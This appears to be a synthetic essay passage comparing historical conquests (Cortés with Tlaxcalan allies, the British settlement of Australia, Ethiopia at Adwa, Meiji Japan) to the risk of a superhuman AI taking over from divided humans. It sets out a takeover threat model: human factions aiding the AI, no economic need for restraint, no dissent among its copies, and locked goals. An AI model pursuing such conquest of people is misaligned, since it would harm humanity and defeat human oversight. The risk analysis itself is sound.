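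Cortés won with the help of tens of thousands of local fighters, who joined him in besieging the Aztec capital. Many came from Tlaxcala, a state the Aztecs had long tried to subdue. The Tlaxcalans had fought Cortés when he arrived and then joined him. In June 1520 the Aztecs drove the Spaniards out of the city and killed several hundred of them, and Tlaxcala sheltered the survivors. Smallpox then killed a large part of the population, including the Aztec ruler. A combined attack by the Aztecs and Tlaxcalans might well have destroyed the expedition.

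The coalition sided with the stronger newcomers because the Aztecs were a familiar enemy and the Spaniards were a small group of strangers. Governments could make the same mistake with AI by helping a dangerous system grow because they fear a rival country more.

The comparison is imperfect. The Spaniards had not planned the epidemic, and their weapons and tactics gave them a far smaller advantage than a superhuman optimizer would have. They also needed local labour and tribute, so they had a reason to keep their new subjects alive. Spanish priests objected to the cruelty, and the crown passed laws against some of it, though colonists often ignored them. An AI that did not need human labour would lack the economic reason for restraint, and there might be no dissenters among its copies.

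The British colonisation of Australia may be a closer parallel in that the settlers mainly wanted the land. When the British arrived in 1788, hundreds of Aboriginal groups lived there with no common government. The settlers spread over more than a century, so the groups faced them at different times. Some groups fought back and forced settlers to abandon farms, but they could not combine across a continent. By the square law of combat, even a much larger population loses its advantage if its parts have to fight one at a time.

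Aboriginal people survived, and the settlers' descendants changed some of their views. In 1992 Australia's highest court rejected the idea that the land had belonged to nobody before the British came. That change came two centuries late, and it depended on goal drift, which an AI might be able to prevent. Unlike Aboriginal groups in 1788, people today can communicate across the world and discuss the danger before it arrives.

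These examples are famous partly because the conquerors won. Ethiopia defeated an Italian invasion at Adwa in 1896 with modern rifles it had bought from Europe. Japan had almost completely given up guns when an American fleet arrived in 1853, as Finnveden and colleagues mention in another context. It then rearmed and defeated Russia in 1905. Both countries survived because they had time to obtain the stronger side's weapons. Japan had half a century, during which the foreign powers improved their weapons only gradually. If AI's abilities keep doubling every few months, people may have far less time to catch up.
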